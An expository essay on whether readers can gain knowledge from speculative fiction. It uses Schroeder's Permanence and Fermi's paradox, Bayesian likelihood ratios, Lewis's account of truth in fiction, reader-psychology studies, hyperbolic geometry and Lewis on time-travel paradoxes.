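# Speculative fiction as a source of knowledge: consistency within a story and evidence about the world

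## The question and the ideas it needs

Speculative fiction is fiction, mostly science fiction and fantasy, set in a world that differs from the actual one in some stated way. Writers often use it to answer questions that scientists have left open, and readers sometimes conclude that an answer may be right. Whether they have learned anything is disputed. Amy Kind's *Learning from Science Fiction* (2022) raises the puzzle that novelists make their stories up, so a textbook would seem to be a better way to learn about space travel or robots. Those who think readers can learn from fiction disagree about what readers gain. The survey *Fiction and Epistemic Value* separates cognitivists, who claim that fiction can give knowledge, from neo-cognitivists, who claim that it gives understanding.

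One useful example is Fermi's paradox, the conflict between the expectation that intelligent life is common and the absence of any sign of it. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1950. The question is older, though, and *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) credits David Viewing with first spelling out the paradox in 1975. Planets are common around stars, the laws of physics and chemistry that allow life are the same everywhere, and life appeared early on Earth. Although a technological species then took about four billion years to evolve here, which might suggest that such species are rare, the galaxy's rocky planets are on average about seven billion years old. If evolution elsewhere keeps roughly to Earth's pace, other technological species should on average be some 2.5 billion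 years ahead of humanity. Yet astronomers have found no signals or machines from other species, and none took over the Earth while life was evolving on it.

In Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002), explorers find plenty of life but almost nobody to talk to, because conscious intelligence is a passing phase. It helps a species deal with the unforeseen, but once the species has mastered its surroundings, it evolves to rely on instinct and loses first its thinking and then its tools. Civilisations keep arising and then returning to ordinary animal life.

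Inside the novel this is a discovery. The characters have found the ruins of dead civilisations wherever they went. On Dis, a fragment of a ring-shaped structure three billion years old, they have deciphered records of still earlier starfaring species, according to extracts in FoAM's *Permanence*, a page of reading notes on the book. Readers have no such evidence, because Schroeder invented the ruins and the records.

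Paul Gilster introduced Schroeder's idea on his weblog, Centauri Dreams, in *A Novel Solution to Fermi's Paradox* (2005), and summed it up with the words "And there's your solution to the Fermi paradox". "Solution" here can mean an answer that would remove the puzzle if it were true, which Schroeder's certainly is, or the answer that is in fact true of the galaxy.

### Consistent, possible, probable, known

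A reader of *Permanence* might draw four conclusions that lie between those two meanings. The most modest is that Schroeder's claim is consistent, meaning free of contradiction. This is true, but the claim that every conscious species stays conscious for ever is also consistent, and the two claims cannot both be true of the same galaxy.

A bolder reader might conclude that the claim is possible. A claim free of contradiction is logically possible, but people usually mean something stronger by "possible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) describes many senses of "cannot", and two of them matter here. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is epistemically possible if what we know does not rule it out, so epistemic possibility varies with the knower. For all the neighbours know, a suspect might be guilty, even though the police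 have confirmed an alibi.

*Permanence* shows why it is better to assess individual claims than whole books. Its explorers travel faster than light, which is the encyclopedia's example of something the laws of nature forbid. If physicists are right about that, Schroeder's world as a whole is physically impossible. But the claim about consciousness could still be true in a galaxy where everyone travels slower than light or stays at home, and nobody knows enough about other species to rule it out.

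Calling the claim probable means that it has a good chance of being true, which is a much stronger statement than calling it possible. For example, a single lottery ticket can win but probably won't. The philosopher Todd Jones (2019) makes a similar point about what a reader must contribute in *The Paradox of Fact from Fiction*. By showing something happening in an invented world, an author may give some evidence that it could happen somewhere. Showing that it could happen under the actual laws of nature takes much more background information, and showing that it has happened takes more still.

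The strongest conclusion is that one now knows the claim is true. If a person knows a claim, it is true, and therefore possible and consistent. But a claim can be possible and consistent without being true, and it can be true without anyone knowing it.

### Knowledge and luck

A true belief is not always knowledge. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a horoscope. If a horoscope happens to be correct about something, a reader who believes it has a true belief but not knowledge. Most philosophers now think that a lack of justification, the older explanation, doesn't fully account for the difference, because a person can have decent grounds for a true belief and still be right by luck. For example, someone who glances at a stopped clock at exactly the minute it shows has a true belief about the time and an ordinary reason for holding it.

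Many philosophers have therefore tied knowledge to reliability. A reliable way of forming beliefs sometimes fails, but its successes are not accidental.

Some novels pass this test on some subjects. Currie and colleagues discuss Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies*, about the court of Henry VIII. A reader who learns from it that Anne Boleyn was tried and executed on charges including treason has good reason to believe it, since historical novelists by convention keep to the major known events. A reader who concludes that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel's character has much weaker grounds. The historical record is equivocal about her character, and Mantel claimed the right to speculate about motive, so if the portrait is accurate, the reader's belief is true only by luck.

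The test also applies to *Permanence*. Science fiction has no convention that invented aliens must match real ones, and Schroeder had no way to find out about real ones. If explorers in the far future established that every conscious species does lose its consciousness, someone who had believed this since 2002 purely because of the novel would have been right in the same way as the horoscope reader.

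Jones objects that the appeal to reliability leaves it unclear which process has to be reliable. "Reading fiction" is too broad, and nobody would call it a reliable way of learning about a subject. "This reader believing this sentence by this author" is too narrow, since a process that happens once has no track record. Jones prefers the older requirement that the believer have evidence. For *Permanence*, the choice between the two accounts makes little difference, because no sensible description of the process makes it a reliable guide to the history of the galaxy, and the reader has no evidence from Dis either.

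Jones does accept one way of getting knowledge with a novel's help, which he calls "fiction suggests – real world attests". After reading Geraldine Brooks's *Caleb's Crossing*, about the first Native American to graduate from Harvard, Jones supposed that the early college had run a school for Native Americans and that weak beer was a common breakfast drink among the Puritans. He came to know these things later, when he looked up what experts had written, so his justification came from the experts rather than the novel. Readers can easily check claims about Puritan breakfasts this way, but claims about the fate of distant species are harder to check, so readers have to rely on evidence they already have.

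### Evidence and Bayes' rule

An observation supports a claim when it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 99. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives it, is then

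$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

After considering the evidence, the odds that a claim is true equal the odds before considering it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The prior probability is the probability that the claim is true before considering the evidence.

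Suppose one person in a hundred has a certain disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 9 per cent of the healthy. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 divided by 9, or 10, so prior odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts these odds to a probability of 10/109, about 9 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are sick test positive, as do 891 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so 90 of the 981 positives are sick. A positive result from this fairly good test multiplies the odds of disease by ten, but the patient is still probably healthy. If the test were positive equally often for the sick and the healthy, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 99, no matter how elaborate the test was.

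Two facts might count as evidence for Schroeder's claim, and one is the existence of his novel *Permanence*. But he seems no more likely to have written it in a galaxy where consciousness is a phase than in one where it lasts. He would have had the same books and seen the same empty sky in both, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the novel's existence leaves the odds about where they were. Any biological reasoning in the book should be judged separately, since it would carry the same weight in an article. The astronomer Milan Ćirković examined that reasoning as a scientific hypothesis in *Permanence – An Adaptationist Solution to Fermi's Paradox?* (2005).

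The other fact, the silence, counts for something, since a galaxy whose civilisations all fade away would probably look empty. How much it counts depends on how surprising the silence would be if Schroeder were wrong, and on recent estimates it would not be very surprising. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) model habitable planets that move at random between four stages, from no life to a "Space Age" in which a species can send and receive interstellar signals. They calculate the probability that a signal would have reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which people could have detected one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability is below 0.42. If other planets generally take about as long to develop as Earth did, it is below 0.06.

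Those medians can serve as a rough guide to what to expect if Schroeder is wrong. In that case silence had at least a 58 per cent chance, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.58, or about 1.7. Someone who began by giving Schroeder's claim 1 chance in 100 should now give it at most about 1.7 chances in 100. On the Earthlike timetable the ratio is at most 1.06, so the probability hardly changes.

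These figures are crude, and the model deals only with signals. Crawford puts more weight on the fact that nobody has appropriated the Earth in billions of years, and the shortness of our 65-year search for signals cannot explain that. But the likelihood ratio compares Schroeder's claim with everything else that might be true, and a galaxy full of visible, long-lived civilisations is only one of the alternatives. Crawford himself thinks that either technological species have been very rare or they are deliberately hiding from us, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis. We would expect an empty-looking sky in both cases. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that even several civilisations that overlapped in time could fail to detect one another if each lasted between 5,000 and 100,000 years. Only their lifespan enters into that result,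 so war would explain the empty sky as well as the loss of consciousness would.

When two hypotheses make the silence equally likely, the silence is no reason to prefer either one. *Permanence* contains a second candidate. One of its characters tells of the Chicxulub, a species that exterminated all its rivals with self-reproducing machines and then died out, which would also leave a quiet galaxy. Ranking the two ideas requires judging how probable each was before considering the silence, and people can reasonably disagree about that. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) assumes that the most mundane explanation, if it is physically feasible, is the most likely to be right, which would presumably rank both of Schroeder's ideas fairly low.

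### Routes from a story to a belief

The most direct way a story could provide knowledge is export, in which a reader takes a claim from the story and believes it. Other ways rely on some merit of the story, such as its consistency, which might show that something is possible, or its coherence, which can make the whole story feel more probable than its parts. A story can also serve as a thought experiment, an imagined case that someone works through to learn something, or as a source of hypotheses for scientists to examine. Even when no feasible observation would bear directly on a hypothesis, there may be grounds for ranking it against its rivals. Some writers have also described the future, so later readers can check their descriptions against what happened.

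## What is true in a story, and what readers carry out of it

A reader can export a claim from a story only if the claim is true in the story, and the words on the page do not settle which claims are. Anyone answering a quiz about Sherlock Holmes would accept that he was a detective who lived at 221B Baker Street and reject that he was a short-order cook in Paris, although no such man lived in either city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives one common explanation, which is that people hear "Holmes lived in Baker Street" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street". The longer sentence is plainly true, but it is harder to say what makes it true.

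Something can't be true in the Sherlock Holmes stories just because Arthur Conan Doyle wrote it. Novelists write some sentences that are not true in their stories, as Vladimir Nabokov did in *Pale Fire*, whose narrator is highly unreliable. They also leave out almost everything that is true in their stories. Conan Doyle had no need to mention that Holmes had two nostrils, or that the walk from Baker Street to Waterloo took him longer than the walk to Paddington, but both are true in the stories. The nostrils and the walk are examples from the philosopher Manuel García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, which defends and amends David Lewis's classic account in *Truth in Fiction* (1978).

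### Lewis's analysis

Lewis used possible worlds to analyze truth in fiction. Possible worlds are complete ways that things might have been, and the actual world is one of them. Lewis saw two problems with the proposal that a claim is true in a story if it holds in every world where the events of the plot take place. The first is that a reader must already have decided what is true in the story to extract the plot from the text, so the proposal comes close to assuming what it should explain. The second is that the plot could take place in the actual world by coincidence. Suppose that a real Victorian detective, unknown to Conan Doyle, did everything that Holmes does. Conan Doyle would still have been writing fiction, and his name "Holmes" would not have referred to that man.

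Lewis's solution was to include the act of telling. A storyteller pretends to report events he knows happened, as Conan Doyle pretended to be Dr Watson publishing his memoirs. So Lewis considers only the worlds where somebody tells the same story as known fact. Our own world is never one of them, even if real events happened to match the story, because here the author was making it up.

The telling worlds still differ widely. In some, Holmes has one nostril, and in others Paddington is further from Baker Street than Waterloo is, because nothing Watson writes rules out either. Lewis therefore gave most weight to the telling worlds most like ours. On his analysis, a claim is true in the story if some telling world where it holds is more like ours, on balance, than any telling world where it does not.

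The two railway stations show how this works. Conan Doyle puts Holmes in Baker Street, London. The text fits a telling world where London is laid out as it really was, and also one where Paddington station is miles to the east. The second departs from the actual world in a way that the text does not require, so the first is closer. It is therefore true in the stories that Paddington is the shorter walk. By the same reasoning, it is true that Holmes has a liver. But it is neither true in the stories that Inspector Lestrade has type O blood nor true that he doesn't, because he has type O in some of the closest worlds and another type in others. Blumberg and Holguín (2024) reject such gaps in *Fictional Reality*. They argue that there is a fact about how many hairs Holmes has on his head, and an answer to every other meaningful question about a work of fiction.

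### Whose facts fill the gaps

In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band" (1892), Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers think Conan Doyle had a Russell's viper in mind. *Truth in Fiction* (2014), a post on the blog Futility Closet, points out that Russell's viper is not a constrictor and could not have climbed the rope. If facts about the actual world fill the gaps in the story, vipers cannot climb ropes there either, so Holmes was wrong and the snake reached its victim some other way. Lewis noted that Conan Doyle never quite states that Holmes was right, but few readers would accept that Holmes was wrong because of a fact about snakes that Conan Doyle did not know.

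A second oddity is that if Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, this is also true in the Holmes stories, although it has nothing to do with them and nobody has ever known it.

Lewis offered another version of the analysis to deal with such cases. It measures closeness to the world as the author's community believed it to be, counting only overt beliefs. A belief is overt if more or less everyone shares it, more or less everyone thinks more or less everyone shares it, and so on. The Victorians had no shared belief about the number of Napoleon's hairs. They also had no shared belief that ruled out a rope-climbing swamp adder, as Holmes calls the snake, so on this version Holmes solved the case.

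The drawback of relying on a community's beliefs, according to the encyclopedia, is that its other beliefs come in as well. God will exist in a typical Victorian novel, even if the novelist takes no position on the matter. In many works, ghosts will exist and women will really be inferior to men, simply because people of the time believed these things. The version based on actual facts is useful for claims such as some critics' view that Hamlet had an Oedipus complex, which no overt belief of Shakespeare's time could make true. Lewis did not choose between the two versions, and thought each captures how some people talk about stories.

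The choice affects what readers carry out of a story. Someone who reads an old novel and takes its unstated background to be fact may pick up false beliefs that the author's contemporaries took for granted.

A story's background also comes from other stories. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) describe an audience that makes believe it is learning about dragons from several tales at once, so a dragon called Scrulch breathes fire even if that detail comes mostly from the other tales. Zombies shuffle in a zombie story even if its author never describes how they walk. Science fiction has many conventions like these, including starships that travel faster than light. They make claims true in a story even though the claims are neither facts about the world nor beliefs of any community.

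Lewis's analysis fails when no possible world could match the story. Conan Doyle put Watson's only war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another, so nobody in any possible world could tell the stories as known fact. Lewis first proposed to count as true only what holds in every consistent corrected version, which makes it true that Watson was wounded but leaves the wound's location unsettled. He later preferred to count whatever holds in at least one consistent fragment of the stories. On that view, it is true in the stories that the wound was in the shoulder and true that it was in the leg, but not true that it was in both.

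### The author sets the puzzle and the answer

If a real detective blamed a murder on a viper that climbed a rope, a zoologist could prove him wrong with a viper and a rope. Holmes can't be proved wrong this way, because Conan Doyle invented the death, the bell-rope and the snake to fit together. Philosophers call this stipulation, which means making something true in a story by deciding that it is.

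Karl Schroeder did the same in *Permanence*, the novel in which conscious intelligence is a passing phase. Real archaeologists who held that theory would risk disproving it each time they dug, since they might find a species that had been thinking and building for a billion years. Schroeder's explorers could make that discovery only if he decided that they should, so their theory survives every test in the book because he chose that it would. Describing ten thousand dead civilisations instead of a few would not have strengthened the case for it. Real ruins on that scale would be overwhelming evidence, but a novelist can invent as many as he likes.

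In Ian McEwan's novel *Atonement* (2001), Briony, a novelist, has spent fifty-nine years trying to make up for a terrible mistake of her youth by writing a novel. She asks how she can do so when, "with her absolute power of deciding outcomes, she is also God", and nobody outside her imagination could forgive her. García-Carpintero (2016), in *Recent Debates on Learning from Fiction*, takes McEwan to suggest that novelists can refer only to things they have made up, so that learning from fiction is as impossible as atoning through it. García-Carpintero contrasts this with Yasunari Kawabata's *Beauty and Sadness* (1964), in which a novelist and a painter work through a tragedy from their own lives, and people learn about the real events from the resulting works.

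An author who decides what happens in a story can choose to make it match what she knows, so Briony's complaint does not support so strong a conclusion. Readers of such a story can learn about something outside the author's imagination, but they can't tell from the story alone which parts match what she knows and which she made up.

Lewis described an understanding between author and reader in which the author undertakes that what is true in the story, at least on general questions, will not depart from what he believes. A reader who knows of this undertaking, and knows that the author is well informed, can learn about the world by working out what is true in the story. Lewis imagined, for example, a scandalous political exposé written by an insider, with characters called "Nicksen" and "Hague".

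Some speculative fiction is meant to be accurate about part of the real world. *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) contrasts two novels about physics. Hal Clement set *Mission of Gravity* (1954) on Mesklin, an invented planet so flattened that gravity is 3 times Earth's at the equator and 700 times Earth's at the poles, but he kept to the actual laws of physics. Richard Garfinkle set *Celestial Matters* (1996) in a universe where Aristotle's science is correct and spacecraft have to contend with the celestial spheres. A reader could reasonably come to believe something about how gravity can vary over a planet's surface from Clement's novel, but would be wrong to draw conclusions about real physics from Garfinkle's. Both novelists worked out their settings in detail, so readers need to know what each set out to do, and not just how careful he was, to decide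 which physics to believe.

### Clearinghouse and factory

The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2000) distinguished two ways of exporting a claim from a story. In one, which she called "narrative as clearinghouse", the author deliberately puts a fact into the story and the reader takes it out again, much as people learn from the testimony of others. *Fiction as a defeater* (Stokke 2025) gives examples such as learning from Mantel's *Wolf Hall* that Thomas Cromwell's father was called Walter, or from *Crime and Punishment* that ordinary Russians in the nineteenth century drank tea from a glass.

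She called the other "narrative as factory". Here the reader comes to see that a claim is true by thinking about the story, which Gendler compared to learning from a model. For example, a reader of *A Christmas Carol* might conclude that greed leads to unhappiness. Lewis had earlier described one form of this, in which a story draws a reader's attention to a claim that the reader's own experience already supports.

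One way to tell a clearinghouse export from a factory export is to imagine the author admitting to inventing the detail. If Dostoyevsky had confessed to inventing the tea glasses, readers would have no reason left to believe in them, because a clearinghouse export depends on the author knowing the fact. Everyone knows that Dickens invented Scrooge, but the lesson about greed is no worse for it, because a factory export depends on readers having the experience or judgement to recognise a truth.

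Schroeder could serve as a clearinghouse for subjects he had read up on, such as astronomy, but not for the history of alien minds. A reader who came to accept his view of consciousness by the factory route, by thinking through the story, would be relying on what they already knew about evolution and intelligence, so the conclusion would be no more reliable than that knowledge.

### Does a novelist tell readers anything?

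The clearinghouse works like testimony, but the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (2012) argued that testimony cannot work so indirectly. In García-Carpintero's example of her argument, Peter is about to book a table for dinner and asks Sally whether John will join them. Sally replies, "John has had dinner". Her primary message is that John has eaten, and her secondary message is that he won't be coming. Fricker holds that Sally can assert only the primary message, because the secondary one is too ambiguous for a speaker to commit to fully, and because Peter has to choose to draw the inference and is therefore responsible for the conclusion.

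On this view, nearly everything a novelist conveys about the world is secondary. In a scene set in Osaka in 1933, Min Jin Lee's novel *Pachinko* shows Japanese strangers smiling politely at a Korean named Yoseb until they hear his accent. Lee's primary message is about Yoseb, who never existed. Readers who conclude that the Japanese of the time looked down on Koreans do so at their own risk.

The *Pachinko* example comes from Stacie Friend, a philosopher who has written several replies to this kind of doubt, including a paper in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics (2023). She points out that novelists sometimes assert things directly. In *The War of the End of the World*, Mario Vargas Llosa describes the outlaws who roamed the Brazilian backlands in the nineteenth century, drawing on the journalist Euclides da Cunha, who had reported on the war there. If readers can learn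 about the outlaws from da Cunha, Friend sees no reason they cannot learn about them from Vargas Llosa.

She agrees that most learning from novels does not happen this way, but she doesn't think it depends on assertion at all. In *Anna Karenina*, Anna looks out of a window and sees Alexey ringing the front doorbell. A reader can learn from this that nineteenth-century Russia had doorbells, though Tolstoy was surely not trying to inform anyone about them and took them for granted.

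The doorbell example comes from Ichino and Currie's *Truth and Trust in Fiction* (2017). On their account, readers treat the way an author writes as a sign of what the author seriously believes. If readers also have reason to think the author is reliable on the subject, they have some reason to share the belief. Currie and colleagues compare this to inferring that it is raining from seeing someone pick up an umbrella on the way out. The person hasn't told anyone that it is raining, but their behaviour is good evidence of rain if they know what the weather is doing.

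This seems a good answer to Fricker as far as knowledge goes. She may be right that an author is not responsible for what a reader infers, though critics often act as if she were wrong. Salman Rushdie complained that the film *Slumdog Millionaire* "piles impossibility on impossibility", and a reviewer of *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing, called it a bizarre departure from the historical record. But who is to blame for a false belief is a separate question from whether a true one is well grounded, and the umbrella example shows that evidence can be good when nobody has vouched for it.

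Ichino and Currie acknowledge the limits of this answer. They call the inferences precarious, especially on questions of value, where readers have little hope of checking independently. They also think that trust, which can make beliefs passed between people more reliable, helps little between author and reader. A reader of science fiction is in a similar position on matters that nobody has observed.

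### Sorting the reliable exports from the rest

Friend's own theory starts from what she calls the Reality Assumption, that everything true of the real world is also true in a story unless something about the work excludes it. This is simpler than Lewis's comparison of worlds, but it has some odd results. García-Carpintero reports a disagreement over whether it makes Donald Trump's 2016 election true in the Holmes stories. One philosopher finds that result absurd, and another is happy to accept it.

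Readers exclude real-world facts from a story one subject at a time. Readers of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* soon stop assuming the ordinary laws of physics, but they still assume ordinary psychology, even for aliens such as Ford Prefect. When he wants six beers before the Earth is destroyed, they understand him. Friend thinks that readers export along the same lines, taking new information from a story on subjects where they think it matches reality. A reader of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* can learn, without coming to believe in ghosts, that many people who escaped from slavery ended up in Cincinnati.

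Readers can misjudge which parts of a story are realistic. Friend cites Michael Crichton's thriller *State of Fear*, which has a conspiracy among climate scientists, as a case where the author is unreliable on a subject that readers might take to be realistic.

Stokke thinks readers should start out more suspicious. He argues that a statement's appearance in a work of fiction is in itself a reason to doubt the grounds for believing it, because authors make up so much of what they write. This holds even when the author has done the research. A. S. Byatt correctly wrote in *The Children's Book* that the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, broke away from an earlier one in 1884. But on Stokke's view, someone who read that sentence with no other evidence would not have good grounds for believing it, since some novels, like *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter*, mix real history with invention.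 Stokke allows that readers very often have the further evidence they need, such as knowing that the book is a historical novel or that the Fabian Society existed.

Friend's and Stokke's views are more alike than they seem, since neither thinks readers are justified in believing something merely because it is in a novel. Friend says that readers may export claims on subjects where they are justified in taking the work to be accurate, and whatever justifies them is the kind of further evidence that Stokke demands.

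An export's reliability depends on whether the author would have written something different if the facts had been different. If the Fabians had split off in 1885, the historical evidence would have been different and Byatt would have written 1885. For the same reason, Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* is a better guide to Anne Boleyn's execution than to her character. If Henry VIII had pardoned Boleyn, the records would show it and Mantel would have written a different book. But if the real Boleyn had been kinder than the character in ways that left no trace in the records, Mantel could have written the same scenes.

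Some invented figures illustrate the size of the gap. Suppose a historical novelist would include Boleyn's execution with probability 0.95 if it happened and 0.01 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 95, so a reader who starts at even odds ends at about 99 per cent after reading about it. Suppose the same novelist would portray Boleyn as malign with probability 0.5 if she was and 0.4 if she was not, since the records leave room for both. The ratio is 1.25, and the same reader ends at about 56 per cent. For the fate of conscious species in *Permanence*, the ratio is about 1, so the reader stays at about 50 per cent.

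### What readers actually believe afterwards

A careful reader would do all this, but psychologists who have tested ordinary readers have found that they pick up claims from stories, often without sorting them very well.

De Smedt and De Cruz describe an experiment in which Marsh and colleagues (2003) gave people stories containing information the researchers had made up. Some participants later claimed to have known it before reading the story. De Smedt and De Cruz find this unsurprising, since keeping track of where information came from takes extra mental effort. But it is a problem for Stokke's advice, because readers can discount a claim for having come from a novel only if they remember that it did. Someone who half remembers that intelligence is usually a passing phase, but has forgotten that the idea came from Schroeder's novel, may take it for a scientific finding.

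Currie and colleagues cite Appel and Richter (2007) and Marsh and Fazio (2006) as evidence that stories can produce false beliefs quite easily. Some of this research found that the difficulty of the style made no statistically significant difference to how much readers believed. It is less clear how long the effects last. Appel and Richter found that the persuasive effects of fiction grew over time, whereas Brodie and colleagues (2001) found that people learned health facts from popular entertainment but did not retain them well.

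Green and Brock (2000) found that labeling a story as fiction did very little to put readers on their guard. Their readers' responses depended instead on transportation, the degree to which they became absorbed in the world of the story. Prentice and Gerrig (1999) gave people a story containing false claims, such as that mental illness is contagious, and told some of them that it was fiction and others that it was fact. Those who thought it was fiction were more likely to accept the claims. Perhaps people check claims less carefully when they don't expect to have to believe them. If so, the label that Stokke treats as a warning can have the opposite effect.

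There are reasons not to make too much of this. Green and Brock tested their readers' opinions immediately after the story, so a reader who agreed that the world is a dangerous place might only have been upset. Currie and colleagues point out that agreeing with such a sentence may express a mood more than a belief about risk. García-Carpintero reports that Friend, and also Ichino and Currie, are cautious about the experimental results, because people have habits of vigilance and are much less credulous about matters that are important to them. That is some reassurance about what readers come to believe about mental illness, but less about extraterrestrials, since few people have anything at stake in being right about the fate of alien civilisations.

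The evidence that fiction improves readers' abilities is weaker than the evidence that it changes their beliefs. Many studies test empathy, or the ability to work out what other people are thinking, right after participants read a short passage. Kidd and Castano (2013) reported a benefit, but Panero and colleagues (2016) failed to replicate it. A meta-analysis by Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) found a small positive effect. Currie and colleagues add that people who read a lot of novels may be more empathic because empathic people like novels. Researchers would have to follow readers for decades to test the usual claim that a lifetime of varied reading improves these abilities.

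Some researchers go further and doubt that fiction affects beliefs at all. Dubourg and Baumard think this is the more reasonable conclusion for now. This view is hard to reconcile with the experiments on invented facts, but it may be right about the deeper changes of outlook that people often credit to novels.

Currie and colleagues mainly discuss broadly realistic fiction, so their discussion applies less to science fiction and fantasy. They do mention one finding about unrealistic stories, from Hopkins and Weisberg (2016). Children who read books in which animals and objects behave like people seem to become more likely to attribute human qualities to real whales and birds, and even to stones and trains.

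## What a consistent story shows about what is possible

A reader who doesn't accept *Permanence* as evidence about real aliens may still feel that Schroeder has shown how things could be, because the explorers' theory is consistent and a consistent story seems to describe something possible. Mathematicians have a strict version of this inference, called a consistency proof, but it establishes less than one might expect.

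### Hyperbolic geometry

Euclid based his geometry on five postulates. The fifth, as schools now teach it, is that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the given line. It is less obvious than the others, and for about two thousand years mathematicians tried to derive it from them, often by assuming that it was false and looking for a contradiction. In the 1820s and 1830s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai made the same assumption but treated the results as a geometry in its own right, now called hyperbolic geometry. In it, many lines through the point miss the given line, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Neither man found a contradiction, but further theorems could still have led to one.

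Eugenio Beltrami supplied the missing argument in 1868. In his model, a "point" is a point inside a circle on an ordinary Euclidean plane, and a "line" is a chord of that circle without its two ends. Given a chord and a point not on it, many chords through the point never meet the first chord, so the fifth postulate fails. His formula for distance makes lengths grow without limit towards the edge of the circle, and with it the other postulates hold.

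Every statement of hyperbolic geometry translates into a statement about chords of a Euclidean circle, so a contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would translate into a contradiction in Euclid's. Hyperbolic geometry is therefore consistent if Euclid's is, a conclusion that later mathematicians drew more explicitly than Beltrami did. This means that if Euclid's geometry is consistent, nobody can derive the fifth postulate from the other four.

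But the proof does not show which geometry describes physical space. Both are consistent, but they make incompatible claims about triangles, so at most one can be exactly right. In his lecture *Geometry and Experience* (1921), Albert Einstein pointed out that the axioms of geometry by themselves concern only "points" and "lines", whatever those may be. To make a claim about the world, one has to add something physical, such as the assumption that rigid rods fit together as Euclid's figures do. Einstein called the combination "practical geometry" and regarded it as a natural science, which measurement can show to be wrong. Henri Poincaré had argued that a measurement tests only the geometry and the physics of the rods together, so anyone determined to keep Euclid's geometry could do so by complicating the physics. Einstein thought Poincaré was right in principle, but that physicists of the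 time had to rely on their rods and clocks.

Starlight provides such a measurement. According to general relativity, a ray that grazes the Sun's edge should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, an arcsecond being 1/3600 of a degree. A Newtonian calculation, which treats light as particles falling past the Sun, gives 0.87. The difference comes from the curvature of space near the Sun. Physicists write the deflection as

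$$\delta = \frac{1+\gamma}{2} \times 1.75 \text{ arcseconds}$$

where γ (gamma) measures how much a mass curves the space around it. If space stays flat, γ is 0 and only the Newtonian half remains. In general relativity γ is 1. Shapiro, Davis and colleagues (2004), in *Measurement of the Solar Gravitational Deflection of Radio Waves*, analysed nearly two million radio observations of distant sources and found that γ was 0.9998, with a standard error of 0.0004. So space near the Sun is not Euclidean. It isn't Bolyai's space either, since its curvature changes from place to place. No amount of checking either geometry for contradictions could have produced that number.

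### Lewis on time travel

David Lewis drew on science fiction to defend the possibility of time travel in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). He conceded that many time-travel stories are inconsistent, but he thought some writers had worked the problems out carefully, particularly Robert Heinlein in "By His Bootstraps" and "All You Zombies". The paper is still the starting point for philosophers who write about time travel, and *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2026), written for its fiftieth anniversary, credits it with influencing every later discussion.

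Lewis answered an apparent contradiction in time travel by distinguishing external time from personal time. If a traveller sets out in 1985, travels for an hour and arrives in 1955, the arrival comes thirty years before the departure in external time, which is time itself, but an hour after it in personal time, which is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. Because a watch can run slow, Lewis defined personal time more carefully as the ordering of the traveller's life in which things happen as they do in other lives, with memories accumulating, food digesting and hair growing. He compared it to distance along a winding mountain railway, where a place two miles due east may be nine miles down the line without contradiction.

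The harder problem is what a traveller could do on arrival. Lewis's example is Tim, who hates his grandfather, a man who died in bed in 1957. Tim builds a time machine, goes back to 1920, buys a rifle and practises. In 1921 he lies in wait twenty yards from the path Grandfather takes to work. It seems that Tim can kill him, because he has the weapon, the skill and a clear shot. But he also can't, because Grandfather lived until 1957 and the year 1921 happens only once. If Tim both can and cannot do the same thing, the story contradicts itself.

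Lewis's answer depends on the meaning of "can". Something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. Lewis said that he could speak Finnish, and an ape could not, given the facts about their throats and nervous systems, but that he could not speak it given that he had never learned the language. In the same way, Tim can kill Grandfather given the facts about the rifle, the range and the training, but not given that Grandfather survived. Both statements about Tim are true relative to their own facts, and a contradiction appears only when someone switches between the two sets of facts in the middle of the argument.

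Tim must therefore fail if the story is to be consistent, but any ordinary mishap could be the cause. He might miss, lose his nerve, or be distracted by a noise. Lewis added a second sniper, Tom, who is not a time traveller and who aims at Grandfather's business partner. The partner lived until 1934, so Tom fails too, but nobody concludes that Tom was unable to shoot him.

A writer who wants Tim to succeed has to invent a world in which time branches, so that Grandfather can die in one branch and live in the other. Lewis accepted that this is also consistent, but pointed out that Tim would not have changed the past, since the events of both branches remain as they were.

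Lewis also accepted that a traveller could learn how to build a time machine from his older self, who knows only because he remembers the conversation. Each step has a cause, but nothing explains where the information came from. Lewis found this strange but not impossible, since most people already accept that the Big Bang, or the decay of a tritium atom, has no explanation.

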